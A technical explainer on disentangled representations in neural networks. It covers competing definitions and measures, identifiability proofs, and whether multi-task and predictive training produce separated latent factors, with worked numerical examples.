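# Whether disentangled representations emerge from open-ended, many-task and predictive learning

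## What is a disentangled representation, and how is one detected?

A disentangled representation is an encoding, inside a neural network, that separates the things that vary independently in the world. A neural network is a program made of many simple units joined by connections, each with a number called its weight. A unit multiplies each incoming signal by the connection's weight, adds the results, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes on the output. Training adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the loss, a measure of the network's error. The network's representation of an input, such as a photograph, is the pattern of values its units take on in response.

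The photograph is a grid of pixels, but a far smaller set of quantities generates it: the position, size and colour of each object. Researchers call these quantities latent factors. None of them appears in the pixels as a number, so a network that reports a ball's size has to compute it. The network may then store size and colour separately or in some mixture. If it stores them separately, whatever a later stage learns about size from red balls would also hold for blue ones, without further training.

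Two networks can give the same answer to every input even if their internals differ throughout, so error rates do not reveal how a network stores what it has computed. Researchers therefore look inside the network, but the field has no single accepted definition of disentanglement, as Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022) point out in *DCI-ES*. At least four different properties go by that name or a similar one, and an example with small numbers is enough to distinguish them.

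### One object, three codes

In a simple example, a scene contains one object, which is either small or large and either red or blue. Its size has the value 1 or 3, and so does its colour, measured as a position on a scale of hues. Two units have to store both values. In the direct code, the first unit equals the size and the second equals the colour. The rotated code rotates the direct code by 45 degrees, so the first unit is (size − colour)/√2 and the second is (size + colour)/√2. In the curved code, the first unit is size × colour and the second is size − colour.

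| Object | Direct code | Rotated code | Curved code |
|---|---|---|---|
| small red (1, 1) | 1, 1 | 0, 1.41 | 1, 0 |
| large red (3, 1) | 3, 1 | 1.41, 2.83 | 3, 2 |
| small blue (1, 3) | 1, 3 | −1.41, 2.83 | 3, −2 |
| large blue (3, 3) | 3, 3 | 0, 4.24 | 9, 0 |

None of these codes loses information, but they differ in how much work it takes to recover size and colour. Even in the curved code, the four objects have four different patterns, and a formula with a square root recovers both properties exactly.

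The usual test of this is a linear probe. An experimenter freezes the network and fits a function that multiplies each unit by a constant, adds the products and adds one more constant. With two units, the probe has three constants, so it can fit the first three objects in the table perfectly in every code. The experimenter therefore holds back the large blue object and tests the probe on it. For the direct code, the size probe copies the first unit and returns 3, the right answer. For the rotated code, the probe is 0.71 × first unit + 0.71 × second unit, and it also returns 3. For the curved code, the probe is 0.5 × first unit + 0.5 × second unit + 0.5, and it returns 5, an error as big as the difference between small and large. The colour probe has the same error.

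If the experimenter had fitted the curved code's size probe to all four objects, holding none out, the probe would have accounted for 94% of the variance in size (r² = 0.94), and the code would have looked nearly perfect.

### Four properties

The direct and rotated codes are abstract, meaning that a linear function can read each factor, even in combinations of factors that weren't used to fit the function. This matters because a unit later in the network starts by taking a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can easily use anything a linear function can read. In *Disentangling Representations Through Multi-Task Learning*, Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024) give the example of a decoder trained to tell ripe bananas from unripe ones. If the representation is abstract, the same decoder can also tell ripe mangos from unripe ones.

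In a disentangled representation, different factors lie along directions approximately at right angles to each other. A code can be abstract without being disentangled. Suppose the first unit encodes size + colour and the second encodes colour alone. Linear probes can read both factors from this skewed code without error on any combination, but a change in size and a change in colour move the activity along lines only 45 degrees apart. This matters when someone intervenes on the activity. The size probe's weights are (1, −1), and pushing the activity one step in that direction raises the size reading by 2 but also lowers the colour reading by 1. In the rotated code, the same kind of push changes only size.

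Not all authors distinguish abstract from disentangled representations in the same way. In their experiments, Vafidis and colleagues call a representation abstract if a linear readout works on unseen combinations, and disentangled if it is orthogonal. Their appendix instead includes approximate orthogonality in the definition of "abstract" and allows a disentangled representation to be non-linear.

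A representation is axis-aligned when each factor has its own unit, not just its own direction across many units. The rotated code is as abstract and orthogonal as the direct code, but only the direct code is axis-aligned. Axis-alignment does not guarantee a linear readout. If the first unit held the square of the size and the second held the colour, the code would be axis-aligned and orthogonal, but a linear probe fitted to sizes 1 and 3 would estimate a size of 2 as 1.75 and a size of 5 as 7.

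Researchers disagree about whether disentanglement should require axis-alignment. Vafidis and colleagues found that linear decoders generalised well even though units in their networks responded to both factors at once, and they conclude that a definition tied to single units would miss such cases. One reason to require axis-alignment is that most networks apply their non-linear function to each unit separately, so the units are not an arbitrary choice of axes. Another is that a person can find and switch off a single unit far more easily than a direction across thousands of units.

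The fourth property, unlike the first three, concerns how a network produces its answers. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) describes an ideal called the unified factored representation (UFR), in which the network implements each function once and independent functions do not interfere. The opposite is the fractured entangled representation (FER). It is fractured because several disconnected pieces do the work of one function, as when one mechanism counts bricks and another counts apples. It is entangled because those pieces also disturb unrelated functions. For example, the units that change the hair colour in a generated portrait might also change the foliage behind it. The paper compares FER to spaghetti code full of copied and pasted logic, and UFR to clean modular software.

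A network can end in the direct code without being unified. For example, one network might have a single circuit that measures size, while another has one circuit for the size of red objects and a second for the size of blue ones, each silent when the other is active. If both end in the direct code, the final two units take the same values in both networks for every object. The code is then abstract, orthogonal and axis-aligned in both, but only the first network is unified. A unified network also need not use the direct code, because it might compute size once and colour once and then store the pair in the rotated or curved code.

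Linear readability, orthogonality and axis-alignment are properties of a layer's activity, so they can be checked from the values the layer takes over many inputs. UFR and FER are properties of the weights and the computation they carry out, so a record of one layer's activity cannot establish either one. Looking at earlier layers helps, because a redundant circuit must have units somewhere in the network.

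### What the measures can miss

Probe accuracy is the most common measure, and its interpretation depends heavily on which data the experimenter holds out. Vafidis and colleagues divide the space of two factors into four quadrants, fit the probe on three and test it on the fourth. They repeat this five times for each held-out quadrant in each of five networks, which gives 100 out-of-distribution scores per setting. In-distribution scores come from probes fitted on examples from every quadrant.

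The two kinds of test can give very different results. del Río, Florea and colleagues (2025), in *Data Distributional Properties As Inductive Bias for Systematic Generalization*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 75,000 generated images of spheres, cubes and cylinders in eight colours. They kept certain colours of cube and cylinder out of the training set. The network named shapes well on familiar pairs, but its accuracy fell by 99% on the missing pairs, far below the one in three expected from guessing. Training on more images of familiar pairs made it slightly worse. These figures are for the whole network doing its task, not for a probe, but an ordinary test set would not have revealed the failure.

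A good probe score shows that a factor can be decoded from a network's activity, but the network may not use that factor. Probing also requires the experimenter to know the factors in advance. *Towards a Unified Representation Evaluation Framework Beyond Downstream Tasks* (2025) observes that strict definitions of disentanglement often apply only to toy datasets with predefined factors.

Researchers measure orthogonality by computing the angle between the weight vectors of probes for different factors. The target is 90 degrees, but that angle means little unless the probes also predict well. In the curved code, the size and colour probes fitted to the first three objects are at exactly 90 degrees, but both mispredict the fourth. Refitting them on all four objects changes the angle to 132 degrees, which is one reason to repeat the fits. In large networks, an angle near 90 degrees can also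 occur by chance, because random directions in a space of many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. With 64 units, two random directions are typically within about 7 degrees of perpendicular.

A measure related to the angle measure tests whether a factor keeps the same direction everywhere. del Río and colleagues subtract the representation of a red cylinder from that of a red cube, do the same for a green pair, and take the cosine of the angle between the two differences. Across their models, this parallelism score correlated at 0.73 with accuracy on unseen colour-shape pairs. A high score also needs careful interpretation. Size in the curved code scores 0.89, even though that code's probe is off by the full range.

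The DCI scores (disentanglement, completeness and informativeness) test for axis-alignment. The experimenter fits a probe for each factor and records how important each unit is for predicting it, in a table R with one row per unit and one column per factor. Rescaling row i to sum to 1 gives a distribution Pᵢ over factors, and the disentanglement of unit i is Dᵢ = 1 − H(Pᵢ), where H is the entropy, a measure of how evenly the importance is spread, scaled to run from 0 to 1. Dᵢ is 1 if the unit matters for only one factor and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. The overall score, D, is the average of the Dᵢ, weighted by each unit's importance. Completeness, C, is the same calculation applied to the columns, so it is high when one unit suffices for each factor. Informativeness, I, is 1 minus the probe's prediction error.

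The direct code scores 1 on all three. The rotated code has I = 1 but D = C = 0, the lowest possible scores for D and C, because each of its units matters equally for size and colour. Yet its factors lie at right angles, while the skewed code, whose factors are 45 degrees apart, gets a higher D of about 0.38 (taking the size of the probe weights as importance, with each unit scaled to the same variance). So D does not measure disentanglement in the sense of orthogonal directions, and a low D is not evidence against a rotated code.

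Eastwood and colleagues make a related point using about a million photographs of a robotic arm that varies in seven known factors. One of their test representations was an even linear mixture of the true factor values. In theory it scores I = 1 and D = 0, and in practice D was between 0.11 and 0.17. They therefore propose another score, explicitness, which measures how simple a probe can be and still do well. Across 30 trained representations, explicitness correlated at 0.96 with the success of linear probes on new tasks, while D and C correlated much more weakly. The new tasks were weighted sums and thresholds of the same factors, which suits a linear code, so the result does not show that mixing is harmless for all tasks.

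The score also depends on the probe. The raw pixels of the robot photographs reached D = 0.84 with a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees, but only 0.22 with a small neural network. The random forest result was well above that of any trained network in the comparison. *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) criticizes the entropy formula itself. A unit that tracks one factor well and the rest equally poorly should score high, but its weak traces of the other factors lower the score. In one such case constructed in the paper, DCI is only 0.6. Other scores also miss some failures. In the tests of *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026), a popular correlation score stayed at 1.0 however many factors the representation had dropped, whether or not the remaining ones made up for the loss.

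All of these measures are computed from a network's activity, and a high D does not guarantee that properties can be controlled separately. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this directly. The researchers generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and fed them to two language models. They then used sparse autoencoders, tools that re-express a network's activity as a long list of features of which few are active at once. The features scored high on D, so most of them tracked a single property, though each property was spread over about ten features. The researchers then turned up the best feature for one property and measured how much the other properties changed. Their selectivity score divides the intended change by the sum of the unintended changes. For one common type of autoencoder on the smaller model, it averaged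 0.29, meaning that side effects outweighed the intended effect. The best type averaged 0.84. Turning up two features together had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, so interactions between features were not the cause. The study covers only four properties, and its features came from a tool fitted after the models were trained.

A weight sweep tests a network's computation directly by varying one connection weight over a range and measuring how the output changes. In the unified network imagined above, doubling the weight that carries size doubles the size reading for both red and blue objects. In the fractured network, doubling the corresponding weight in the red circuit changes readings of 1 and 3 to 2 and 6 for red objects but doesn't affect the readings for blue ones. If that weight also fed the colour unit, and another path had been cancelling its contribution, the sweep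 would change the colour reading too, and the network would be entangled as well as fractured. Weight sweeps differ from the familiar demonstrations in which changing one variable of an image generator makes a face turn or smile, because those demonstrations change the network's activity and leave its weights fixed.

Kumar and colleagues rely on weight sweeps, mainly for a small network that draws a skull. They chose the displayed sweeps by hand, aiming to show each network at its best while staying representative, and judged the results by eye, though they also published the full set. The method yields no score or threshold. It also requires seeing the network's entire output at once, which is possible for a single picture but not for a language model. Sweeping single weights could miss a function that is unified along a direction no single weight controls. To check for this, they moved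 a whole column of weights in a random direction, equivalent to sweeping one weight after rotating the layer's axes at random.

### Explicit and incidental pressure

A network may separate factors or functions because its designers applied explicit pressure, meaning a label, constraint or loss term added for that purpose. The classic example is β-VAE, which Irina Higgins and colleagues published in 2017. A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs the image from it, while a term in its loss pushes the code towards a simple distribution with independent components. β-VAE multiplies that term by a number β greater than 1, which strengthens the pressure towards independence but loses some accuracy in the reconstructed image.

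The approach partly worked. On the robot photographs, with a small neural network as the probe, Eastwood and colleagues measured D at 0.15 for an ordinary VAE and 0.46 for β-VAE, while informativeness fell from 0.99 to 0.96. On a set of rendered cars, D rose less, from 0.18 to 0.27. β-VAE is now mostly of historical interest, but the approach continues. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) adds an autoencoder-based auxiliary loss to try to produce UFR.

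Incidental pressure is a feature of the data, tasks, network or loss that has another purpose but also favours separation, such as the number of colours in a training set. When del Río and colleagues raised that number from 8 to 216, accuracy on shapes in unseen colours rose by 89 percentage points, although the loss had no term for separation. With so many colours, memorising each pairing of colour and shape presumably becomes harder than learning shape on its own. However, D and C rose only for the representations that the network used to name shapes, and fell for those it used to name colours.

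Whether a penalty counts as explicit or incidental depends on why an engineer adds it. A penalty that keeps most units inactive is incidental if it is meant to save energy and explicit if it is meant to separate factors, even though the mathematics is the same. The distinction matters for claims that disentanglement emerges by itself, because such a claim fails if someone designed the loss to produce it.

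### Three kinds of training

Researchers have made such claims for three kinds of training. One is open-ended search, which keeps collecting new and interesting results without a fixed final objective. Kumar and colleagues argue that networks from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by picking the ones they liked, come close to UFR. The question is whether the open-ended search produced the reusable parts or something else about those networks did, such as how they grew from small beginnings.

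Another possible source of disentangled representations is training on many tasks or generated worlds. A network that must answer many different questions about the same input cannot tailor its representation to any one of them, and Vafidis and colleagues argue that under certain conditions this forces it to represent the latent factors explicitly. The questions are how strict those conditions are, and whether anything similar happens to agents that learn to act in large collections of artificial worlds.

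The remaining kind is prediction in representation space. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) predicts the representation of one view or moment from that of another, without reconstructing the input. The question here is whether the representation is identifiable, meaning that every optimal solution matches the true factors up to a stated ambiguity. If that ambiguity includes rotations, the direct code and the rotated one predict equally well, so we can't distinguish them by how well they predict.

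The evidence for disentanglement comes from two kinds of test, and a network could pass either one and fail the other. Vafidis and colleagues base their case for many-task training on probe scores and decoder angles, which measure activity. The case for Picbreeder rests on pictures of individual units and on weight sweeps.

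## Why does fitting the data well not guarantee disentanglement?

Different sets of latent factors can generate the same data, so a network can fit the data perfectly and still recover the wrong set. Statisticians call this a failure of identifiability. A model is identifiable if different parameter values always produce different distributions of data. If two values produce the same distribution, we can't tell which one is right, even with unlimited data.

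*Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) gives the example of a computer that simulates coin flips. It draws a number from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports heads if the number is zero or more. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ. It is 84% whether μ and σ are both 1 or both 2, so an observer who sees only heads and tails can learn the ratio but not μ or σ themselves. A better estimation method would not help, because this limitation comes from the model.

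For representations, the unknowns include the function that turns factors into data. Researchers usually count the factors as recovered even if their order or scale differs, because a code that stores colour before size, or size in inches instead of centimetres, still keeps the two separate.

### Two factors rotated by 45 degrees

Suppose a scene has two latent factors, s₁ and s₂. They are independent, so the value of one gives no information about the other, and each follows the standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. Their joint density is the product of two bell curves:

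p(s₁, s₂) = (1/2π) exp(−(s₁² + s₂²)/2)

Rotating the factors by 45 degrees gives u = (s₁ − s₂)/√2 and v = (s₁ + s₂)/√2, as in the rotated code of the previous section. A rotation leaves distances from the origin unchanged, so u² + v² = s₁² + s₂². It also leaves areas unchanged, so the density of the new pair is

p(u, v) = (1/2π) exp(−(u² + v²)/2)

This is again a product of two bell curves, so u and v are also independent and standard normal.

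Let f be the function that renders a picture from s₁ and s₂. The function g(u, v) = f((u + v)/√2, (v − u)/√2) undoes the rotation and then renders the same picture. A world with factors s₁ and s₂ and renderer f therefore produces every picture exactly as often as a world with factors u and v and renderer g. A method that uses only the pictures gives the same answer in both worlds, so it cannot find the individual factors in both. The same argument works for almost any other angle.

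A rotation is a mild ambiguity because it loses only axis-alignment, but normally distributed factors also allow worse mixtures. Suppose we rotate each point around the origin by 90 degrees per unit of distance from the origin. This swirl also preserves areas and distances from the origin, so the new pair of coordinates is again independent and standard normal. With s₂ fixed at 0, the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 of s₁ become (0, 0), (0, 1), (−2, 0) and (0, −3). A linear probe for s₁ that is correct on the first two points returns −3 for the last, instead of 3.

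### Other distributions

For most other distributions, a plain rotation does not keep the factors independent. If two independent factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, their combinations fill a square, and the rotated combinations fill a diamond. At the diamond's left and right corners, only one value of v is possible, so knowing u can help predict v. Independent component analysis (ICA) uses this by searching for independent components. If the data are a linear mixture of independent factors, and at most one factor is normal, the independent components are the true factors, up to order, sign and scale.

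A camera, however, mixes factors nonlinearly. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999) proved in *Nonlinear independent component analysis* that if the mixing function can be anything, there are always infinitely many solutions. *Nonlinear independent component analysis for principled disentanglement in unsupervised deep learning* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Morioka, 2023) traces one way to build a false solution to work by Darmois in the 1950s. The method replaces the first measured variable, x₁, with its percentile, then x₂ with its percentile among cases with the same x₁, and so on. Each new variable is evenly spread whatever the values of the earlier ones, so all of them are independent. Yet the first is only x₁ on a new scale. If x₁ is the brightness of one pixel, that brightness would count as an underlying factor of the scene, and so would the brightness of any other pixel that came first.

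Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a similar result for disentanglement. For any two or more independent continuous factors, infinitely many one-to-one functions produce new variables with the same joint distribution, even though each new variable depends on every original factor almost everywhere. The proof converts each factor to its percentile and each percentile to the matching value of a standard normal distribution, rotates the result, and reverses the conversions.

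For two evenly spread factors, the 45-degree version leaves the point (0.5, 0.5) where it is. Raising the first factor to 0.84 moves the code to (0.76, 0.76), and raising it to 0.98 moves the code to (0.93, 0.93). Changing one factor changes both new variables, by amounts that are not proportional to the change in the factor. The conversions make the overall mapping nonlinear, so a linear probe cannot read the factors exactly and the code is not even abstract.

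### What the proofs rule out

The two proofs show that no method can recover the factors in every possible world from separate, unlabelled observations alone. As Locatello and colleagues point out, a method might still succeed in worlds with a particular structure. This requires assuming that the world has that structure and using a training method biased towards solutions that match it. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, call identifiability "a joint statement" about the world and the learner.

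Disentanglement "without explicit pressure" therefore cannot mean disentanglement without any assumption. It can only mean that the pressure is incidental.

A penalty on statistical dependence between units does not guarantee disentanglement either. It cannot distinguish s₁ and s₂ from u and v, because the variables in each pair are independent. Most methods for unsupervised disentanglement in 2018 relied on a penalty of this general kind. To test how well they worked, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, using six VAE-based methods, including β-VAE, on seven sets of images. They ran each method at six penalty strengths, with 50 random seeds per strength to vary chance elements of training such as the starting weights. They kept the network architecture and optimiser the same, and scored the results with six measures of disentanglement, including D.

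On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in the scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the remaining 41% came from the random seed. In many cases, a model with a good seed and a poor penalty strength scored higher than one with a bad seed and a good penalty strength.

Good runs are also hard to recognise, because all six measures require knowledge of the true factors. The researchers found no quantity computable without labels, such as image reconstruction error, that reliably tracked the scores. They also tried choosing a method and penalty strength on one dataset and reusing them elsewhere. The chosen settings matched or beat a randomly selected model in 80.7% of trials when only the seed changed, and in 59.3% when the dataset changed. When both the dataset and the measure changed, the figure was 54.9%, little better than chance.

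Representations with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably help a later classifier learn from fewer examples either, although few of these models may have been disentangled enough for a fair test. The six measures also compare factors with single units, so some of the variation between seeds may reflect harmless rotations of the representation. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the study, adds that the measures do not always agree on which models are disentangled.

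### Structure that restores identifiability

Since 2016, researchers have proved that several kinds of extra structure can make the factors identifiable, each under further technical conditions:

- **Time.** Independent factors must stay independent across every delay, for example between s₁ now and s₂ a second ago, and most mixtures fail this test.
- **Auxiliary variables.** A known variable, such as the time period, patient or country, changes the distributions of the factors, and a solution must keep them independent under every condition.
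- **Paired views.** Two observations of the same scene share some of their factors. Klindt and colleagues prove that one predictive method can use such pairs to recover normal factors up to a rotation.
- **Many labels.** Labels for enough different tasks can constrain the representation, as Vafidis and colleagues argue.
- **Sparse effects.** Each factor influences only a few of the measured variables, while a mixture of factors would influence more.
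- **Interventions.** Someone changes one factor directly, which reveals its separate effect.

The 45-degree example shows how an auxiliary variable can help. The covariance of u and v is half the difference between the variances of s₁ and s₂. Suppose both variances are 1 in the first half of a recording, but the variance of s₁ rises to 4 in the second half. The covariance of u and v is then 0 in the first half and 1.5 in the second, so u and v are no longer independent and a method can reject them. If both variances had risen to 4, the covariance would have stayed at 0 and the method could not have rejected u and v this way.

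### Orthogonal effects and all combinations

*Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) relies on assumptions about how the factors affect the data and which combinations of factors can occur, rather than on any of these aids. It allows the factors to be correlated.

Their main assumption is that different factors have orthogonal effects, an idea that builds on Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?*. A small increase in factor zᵢ changes each pixel by some amount, and these amounts form a vector, ∂f/∂zᵢ. For any two factors, the vectors must be at right angles at every point:

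(∂f/∂zᵢ) · (∂f/∂zⱼ) = 0

This condition applies to the data, not the network's activity. Slightly enlarging a ball changes the pixels around its rim, while recolouring it mainly changes the pixels inside it, so the two effects are nearly orthogonal. But a ball's real size and its distance from the camera both change how large it looks, so their effects overlap heavily and violate the condition.

The other assumption is that each factor has a limited range and that every combination of values is possible, however rare. Altitude and temperature are correlated, for example, but a heated room on a mountain is both high and warm.

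Simon and colleagues illustrate the need for this assumption with a ball on a rectangular field. Its position could be described by distances along the two sides, or by a distance and an angle from the centre. The two factors have orthogonal effects in both descriptions, since moving outwards is at right angles to moving around the centre. But the ball can reach the greatest distances from the centre only in the directions of the corners, so only the first description allows all combinations of values. On a field shaped like a slice of a ring, a distance and an angle from the ring's centre would satisfy the assumption instead.

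Each of the two assumptions excludes a false solution that the other allows. Rotating a square of factor values into a diamond keeps the effects orthogonal, but some combinations of the new variables' values no longer occur. The bent rotation from Locatello and colleagues' proof fills the whole square, but the effects of its new variables are not orthogonal. For example, if the data are just the two factor values, these effects are about 118 degrees apart at the point (0.84, 0.5).

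Suppose two explanations both fit the data and satisfy the assumptions. The proof concerns the function that converts one's factors into the other's. Orthogonality implies that, near any point, this function can only rescale the factors, rotate them (possibly with a reflection) and rescale them again. With two factors, each ranging from 0 to 1, the function must also map one full square onto another, taking sides to sides and corners to corners. Along the sides, the rotation can therefore only swap or flip the axes.

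The rotation could still vary inside the square, so Simon and colleagues add a condition to their orthogonality assumption. If the rotation stays constant to every order when each factor varies alone, it must also stay constant when the factors vary together. At a corner, the rotation is constant along both sides, so the condition makes it constant near the corner. A smoothness assumption extends this to the whole square, so the factors can only be reordered, flipped or rescaled.

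This further condition is essential. On a square field with coordinates x and y between 0 and 1, let a = x + 0.1 sin(πx) cos(πy), and let b be constant along the curves that cross the lines of constant a at right angles. If the data are the ball's position, a and b, like x and y, have orthogonal effects and can occur in every combination. But a mixes x and y, because moving the ball from y = 0 to y = 1 with x fixed at 0.5 changes a from 0.6 to 0.4. The condition rules out accepting both (x, y) and (a, b) as possible factors, but it doesn't determine which pair to keep. Simon and colleagues defend it by arguing that an effect of several factors jointly, but of none individually, would belong to no factor.

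The theorem does not contradict the 45-degree example either, because normally distributed factors are unbounded. A companion result covers unbounded independent factors, but only if at most one of them is normally distributed.

To test the theory, the researchers trained 720 normalising flows, networks that learn a reversible function between data and a code. The artificial data had 3, 6 or 9 factors and satisfied the theory's assumptions. All the networks fitted the data about equally well, but those trained in the ordinary way consistently failed to recover the factors. Networks trained with an extra loss term that favours orthogonal effects often recovered them almost perfectly, even when the factors were correlated. That term is an explicit pressure towards disentanglement, and applying it efficiently to high-dimensional data remains an open problem.

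A similar pressure can also be a side effect of a modelling choice. An ordinary VAE adds separate random noise to each unit of its code, usually to keep the calculations simple, and earlier theoretical work had found that this favours units with orthogonal effects. When Simon and colleagues gave β-VAE a more flexible form of noise, D fell from 0.19 to 0.10 on images of simple shapes and from 0.53 to 0.18 on rendered 3D scenes. The penalty towards independence was still in place, so it alone cannot explain the ordinary β-VAE's higher scores. But those scores varied widely across the ten seeds, by ±0.30 on the 3D scenes, and the flexible noise may have affected training in other ways.

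## Does training on many tasks at once produce disentangled representations?

A network trained for one task can discard everything in its input that does not affect the answer, but a network trained for many tasks has to keep more. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) develops this idea into the multitask scaling hypothesis. Each task rules out some representations, so fewer remain as tasks are added, and networks trained on more tasks should become more alike. Among 78 vision models, those that solved more tasks in a standard benchmark represented images more similarly to one another.

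The argument concerns how many representations remain possible, but it does not determine their form. A network with flexible enough later layers could answer any question about size and colour from the direct, the rotated or the curved code. Similarity between networks does not show that their representations are disentangled either. Two networks that both use the curved code are perfectly similar, and a measure that ignores rotations would also rate a network with the direct code and one with the rotated code as perfectly similar. Huh and colleagues accept that networks can agree on all the training data and still differ internally, and they propose a bias towards simple solutions as a separate reason for convergence.

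In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park (2026) tested the hypothesis by training transformers on seven geometric tasks involving 5,075 real cities, identified only by code numbers. The tasks included computing the distance between two cities and the area of the triangle formed by three. Networks trained on a single task arranged the cities very differently from one another, sometimes even when only the random seed differed. Networks trained on two or three tasks were much more alike, even if they had no task in common. Their average similarity in the later layers was about 0.85 on CKA, a scale from 0 to 1 that ignores rotations. But linear probes could also read the cities' coordinates from most of the single-task networks, so the coordinates could be readable without convergence.

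### From probabilities to coordinates

Vafidis and colleagues prove what form the representation must take in one setting. A scene has D latent factors, which make up a vector x*. At each time step, the network receives f(X(t)), where X(t) = x* + noise is a noisy measurement of the factors and f is a function that scrambles it. The network never receives x* itself. The noise is normally distributed, with standard deviation σ in every factor. The function f can be highly nonlinear, but it must be one-to-one so that it loses no information.

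The network has to answer N yes-or-no questions about the scene. Question i asks whether cᵢ · x* > bᵢ, or in other words, on which side of a flat boundary in factor space the scene lies. With two factors, the boundary is a straight line. The vector cᵢ has length 1 and is perpendicular to the boundary. The theorem applies to any network that gives the correct probability of "yes" for every question, given the measurements so far. The proof has three main steps:

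1. **Measurements to an average.** After t measurements, their average, μ, contains everything they reveal about the factors. Its standard error is σ/√t for each factor. Scrambling does not change this, because f is one-to-one.
2. **Probabilities to distances.** The correct probability of "yes" is p = Φ(k√t/σ), where k = c · μ − b is the signed distance from the boundary to μ, and Φ(u) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below u. Since Φ always increases, the formula can run backwards: k = (σ/√t) Φ⁻¹(p).
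3. **Distances to coordinates.** Each distance gives one linear equation, c · μ = k + b. If the boundaries face in D independent directions, the equations have exactly one solution.

The last step resembles the way a phone works out its position from its distances to several masts.

Suppose the factors are size and colour, the noise has σ = 1 and the network has received four measurements. The standard error is then 0.5. The network gives these probabilities for three questions:

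| Question | Probability of "yes" | Distance in standard errors | Distance k | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is 0.6 × size + 0.8 × colour > 2? | 88.5% | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 × size + 0.8 × colour = 2.6 |
| Is 0.8 × size − 0.6 × colour > 1? | 94.5% | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 × size − 0.6 × colour = 1.8 |
| Is 0.8 × size + 0.6 × colour > 2? | 97.7% | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 × size + 0.6 × colour = 3.0 |

The first two equations give a size of 3 and a colour of 1, and the third is consistent with these values. None of the questions was about size or colour alone. With only the first question, a size of 1 and a colour of 2.5 would have fitted just as well.

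This derivation depends on noise. Without it, every correct probability would be 0% or 100%, which shows which side of a boundary a point is on but not how far away it is. Three lines divide a plane into at most seven regions, so a network could answer all three questions perfectly by storing only the point's region. The noise also has to be added before the scrambling function f is applied. Vafidis and colleagues compare f to crumpling a sheet of paper. Noise added before crumpling moves a point along the sheet, but noise added afterwards can move it onto a different fold, far away on the flat sheet. If the noise is added afterwards, the theorem holds only if the noise is small compared with the gaps between folds.

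### Why the readout is linear and the directions become orthogonal

So far, the proof shows only that the network's answers contain the coordinates. Whether a linear probe can read them depends on how the network produces its probabilities. Networks usually apply a sigmoid, an S-shaped function, to a number z, the log-odds of "yes". The sigmoid has nearly the same shape as Φ, so sigmoid(z) ≈ Φ(0.5886z). The inverse of Φ therefore almost cancels the sigmoid, and each distance in standard errors is about 0.5886z. If the rows of a matrix C are the vectors cᵢ, the solution of all the equations becomes

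μ ≈ (CᵀC)⁻¹Cᵀ(0.5886 (σ/√t) z + b)

This is a linear function of z plus a constant, so the network's final numbers form an abstract representation of μ. In the example, the log-odds are 2.04, 2.85 and 3.76, and the formula gives a size of 3.07 and a colour of 1.01, close to the exact values of 3 and 1.

The approximation gets worse far from a boundary, giving 8.9 standard errors when the true distance is five. In the main experiments of Vafidis and colleagues, each factor ranges over one unit, and a scene 0.22 from a boundary is already five standard errors away. The evidence that a linear readout works across the whole space is therefore mostly experimental. The researchers argue that the error stretches and compresses the representation without folding it, so a linear probe should still work approximately.

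The angle between two factors' directions in the code depends on the task boundaries. In the example, increasing size by one unit shifts the three distances by 0.6, 0.8 and 0.8, while increasing colour by one unit shifts them by 0.8, −0.6 and 0.6. These directions are 71 degrees apart, so the code is abstract but only roughly orthogonal. With many random boundaries, the products of matching entries in the two lists of shifts tend to cancel, which brings the angle close to 90 degrees. For two factors and 24 random boundaries, it is typically within about 8 degrees of 90. This is why the theorem needs only D suitable tasks for linear readability but many more than D for orthogonality.

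### What happened in trained networks

Trained networks are only approximately optimal, so Vafidis and colleagues tested how closely they follow the theory. Their main experiments used two factors and 20 measurements with noise of σ = 0.2. A fixed random network scrambled each measurement into 40 numbers. They mainly trained 64-unit recurrent neural networks (RNNs), which update an internal state at every time step. With 24 tasks, linear probes reached a median r² of 0.96 on held-out quadrants of factor space and 0.97 on familiar ones. Averaging the 20 noisy measurements perfectly would give only about 0.976.

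The result held for more than one architecture. LSTMs, recurrent networks with gates that control what they remember, performed best. Transformers did well with as few as two tasks. They had the architecture of the language model GPT-2 but with a single layer, and the researchers trained them from scratch only on the measurements.

The number of tasks mattered roughly as predicted. When the researchers increased the number of factors, probes did badly on unseen regions if there were fewer tasks than factors. Probes on transformers did almost perfectly once the number of tasks reached the number of factors, while probes on RNNs often improved more gradually. The angles between probes were also close to 90 degrees in transformers as soon as the two numbers were equal, but in RNNs only with many more tasks than factors. The theorem does not explain this difference. It concerns the inputs to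 the sigmoids, and a layer of weights between the hidden units and those inputs can change the angles, though not whether a linear readout exists.

In both the RNNs and the transformers, units responded to both factors, which neuroscientists call mixed selectivity. Only about 10% of the RNN's units were active at any time, although the loss contained no term for sparse activity. The transformers' activity was not sparse, so sparse activity and orthogonal factors need not occur together.

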